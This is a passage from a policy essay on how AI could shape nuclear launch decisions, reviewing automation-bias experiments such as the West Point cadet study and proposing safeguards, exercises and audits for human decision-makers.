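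During the June 1980 false alarms, different command posts saw different attacks on their screens, which was one clue that the data was false. A program that merged those screens into one consistent picture might have removed the clue. Shanahan, quoted by the Arms Control Association, has warned that using AI to combine data from many sources "may create false confidence". He also thinks today's leading models bring a risk of "epistemic capture", which he considers potentially more dangerous than ordinary automation bias. The phrase suggests a commander whose only remaining picture of events comes from the machine.

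An enemy could exploit this dependence. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a talk for the Pugwash disarmament conference, Lin listed the use of AI to feed disinformation to decision-makers as one of the subjects that need research. One forged message could mislead every adviser if they all read the same summary, though human advisers can also be fooled by forgeries.

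Software could also make dissenting views easier to notice. Engineers could set it up to show the best argument against the majority view, the name of the analyst who made it and what evidence would settle the matter. That might be valuable on a conference call with only STRATCOM's commander and a duty officer, since they might not argue for waiting. None of the experiments described below tested whether such a summary would change a leader's mind.

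### Pressure to decide sooner

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* suggests that AI could give the president more time to think by processing satellite, radar and intelligence data more quickly. Whether the president benefits depends on how officers use the time saved.

In Blair's timeline for an attack with land-based missiles, the president decides 17 minutes after launch. Saving two minutes at the start would give the president longer to deliberate only if that deadline stayed the same. If commanders moved the deadline two minutes earlier, the president would have to decide at 15 minutes, possibly just as the last radar data arrived. The president would have no more time to deliberate, and there would be two fewer minutes in which someone might find a mistake.

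Commanders might want the earlier deadline because it would leave more time to launch the missiles in silos. Faster systems on one side could also make the other side hurry. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, but says machine speed is one way AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

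More information can also take up officials' time. Slovic and Lin describe a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects enemy missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Officials then have to assess a movement they might not otherwise have noticed. If such reports arrive faster than officials can assess them, even an accurate system could push officials towards a bad decision.

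### Do people follow a machine's advice?

All these kinds of influence depend partly on how people respond to AI. They might accept bad advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of rejecting good advice. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. If officers ignored a program that had correctly flagged a false alarm, they would lose AI's main benefit in missile warning.

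Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Trust in the advice varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. Automation bias roughly followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are more overconfident than people with a lot.

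In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table shows how often each group changed its answer after receiving advice.

| Advice | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| From an AI program | 6.5% | 12.1% |
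| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From a source described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From a source described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The overall rates in the paper's summary statistics are higher, at 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the cadets switched much less often in both sets of figures. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials.

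Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had more reason to stick with their own answers. The comparison of switching rates does not adjust for this.

The cadets paid attention to whether a source had been well tested, which is usually sensible. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so sources described as well tested were no more likely to be right. Officials could trust a program for its excellent peacetime record in the same way, and it could then fail in its first real crisis. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy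 varied.

Studies of more senior officers and more serious decisions also suggest that military people do not trust AI blindly. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Most were between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war and rated their trust in the AI used in each. The descriptions varied in features such as the AI's precision, its purpose and the number of civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise AI to 0.70 for the most precise. Using AI for intelligence instead of strikes raised trust by about 0.07, and international regulation also increased it.

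Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read descriptions of a new technology that army forces used against an enemy. They rated their trust without having to accept or reject any advice. The survey shows which features make AI more acceptable to senior officers, but it provides little evidence of what they would do when the AI was wrong.

The most realistic test, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close copy of an AI system for military targeting. It found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the program's recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. These findings come from the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), and the abstract gives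 no sample size or effect sizes.

If people become more sceptical of AI as the expected harm grows, a president might well resist a program that recommended a nuclear strike. But the president might accept the program's estimate that missiles were on the way, because it would seem like a fact rather than a proposal to kill people.

The cadets had been told how to identify the aircraft, and they looked at it and chose an answer before receiving advice. A president would have no satellite image to interpret and no first answer to defend, so the experiment could underestimate how much influence a machine's report would have. It could also overestimate that influence, because it lasted about 12 minutes with no lives at stake, and a president would have advisers who could challenge the report.

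### The dispute over AI advice

Peters, Slovic and Lin agree that people should make the decision. Peters writes that humans should never let AI determine military courses of action or targets, and he wants commanders to treat a forecast as only one input. Slovic and Lin think catastrophe could follow even if humans always made these decisions.

Peters disagrees with Slovic and Lin about how much better information would help. Peters assumes that a commander who understood the enemy's likely response would make a wiser choice. Slovic and Lin answer that people can misuse accurate facts, and want institutions to protect leaders "from their worst impulses, even when AI pressures them to act". Their survey supports the claim that people can misuse accurate facts. But neither the survey nor Peters's numbers show whether AI would make people's judgment better or worse, because no AI took part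 in the survey and the numbers are hypothetical.

Peters has the stronger argument in a slow regional war, when staff could spend hours examining an AI forecast and comparing it with their own. If they refused to look at it, they would have only untested human guesses. In a missile attack, a president could not examine a forecast in any depth, and Slovic and Lin's warning about overloaded minds applies much more strongly.

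Scharre and Depp, two defence analysts, argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they write that nuclear uses of AI are now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, though some nuclear work continues, such as on cybersecurity. That suggests the Pentagon is not rushing to build the adviser Peters wants. But they note that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. If a president considered using nuclear weapons in a war like that one, much of the information could come from the AI tools used for conventional operations.

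*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also identifies benefits in planning and predictive maintenance but insists on human judgment in critical decisions. This distinction is sensible as long as people have time to check the plans. Lawyers and engineers could review an AI-drafted option far more thoroughly in six months than in six minutes.

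### Safeguards for each kind of influence

The table lists specific measures, because a general promise to keep a human in the loop would not fix a hidden weight or a missing option. Some follow from the experiments and false alarms, and others from proposals by Slovic, Weiner and the arms control groups.

| Influence | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a warning | A source of sensor data that bypasses the shared software, and a display of what the estimate assumes | Checking it uses up minutes |
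| Ranking of options | "Do not launch" and "pause and verify" on every list, with separate risks instead of one score | A briefer can hurry past them |
| Forecasts | A range instead of a single figure, and a human estimate written down before anyone sees the machine's | Neither estimate has a nuclear record to support it |
| Fast new options | At least one alternative that people wrote without AI, and a minimum time for review | It slows a response |
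| Summaries | A record of what the software removed, and time for a dissenting adviser to speak | Nobody could read a long record during a missile attack |
| Faster decisions | A rule that gives the time saved to checking and deliberation | Commanders may want a larger margin for launching |

Writing down a human estimate before seeing the machine's would take little effort, and the West Point experiment gives some reason to think it would help, because people who had already chosen an answer seldom changed it. For the same reason, advisers might cling to a bad estimate when the machine's was right, so they should have to explain a large difference instead of automatically preferring either figure.

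Explanations of an AI's output led to better judgment in *Black Box Warfare*, but Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite research favouring designs that make users check the output independently. On a warning display, a button that opened the raw radar data would probably be more useful than a paragraph on how the program reached its conclusion.

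#### Rehearsing with a program that is wrong

Officers would rarely see a reliable AI program fail. In 1979 and 1980, crews held about 200 routine missile conferences a month. At that rate, a program that made one serious error per 10,000 cases would make one about every four years, and many officers would finish their posting without seeing one. Exercises should therefore include wrong AI reports that are stated with high confidence, as well as correct ones that the staff are inclined to reject.

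Exercises that simulate AI failures would have to run on equipment with no connection to the live system. The false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack got into the live warning displays. A realistic simulated AI failure could cause the same confusion if it reached the live system.

Presidents would also need to take part in exercises, since few have rehearsed the decision even without AI. But exercises could not prove that a system was safe. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls them "crucial, yet insufficient" because no current simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

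#### Reviews, audits and agreements

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, so a review team would need specialists in each.

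The reviewers would also have to look beyond accidents and unauthorised launches, because a president who ordered a strike after reading a misleading summary would have given a deliberate and valid order. To find misleading summaries, they would have to trace a warning or an option from the original data to the president's briefing and check what the software had added, changed or removed at each step. They should include conventional intelligence tools if their output could reach a nuclear decision conference.

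In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits of the safeguards. He also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This second change would help with several of the difficulties in the table, because officers who did not have to launch within minutes could consult the separate data, hear the dissenting adviser and check the new option.

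Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says it is looking for measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept. It thinks nuclear AI may offer more room for agreement than other areas of AI or nuclear policy.

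An agreement would be hard to verify because no government is likely to let a rival inspect its warning software. Governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures, such as how they keep warning channels separate, but each would have to trust much of what the other said. The United States could adopt most of the measures in the table without an agreement. A separate warning channel, for instance, would help US officers catch a false alarm even if Russia and China did not have one.
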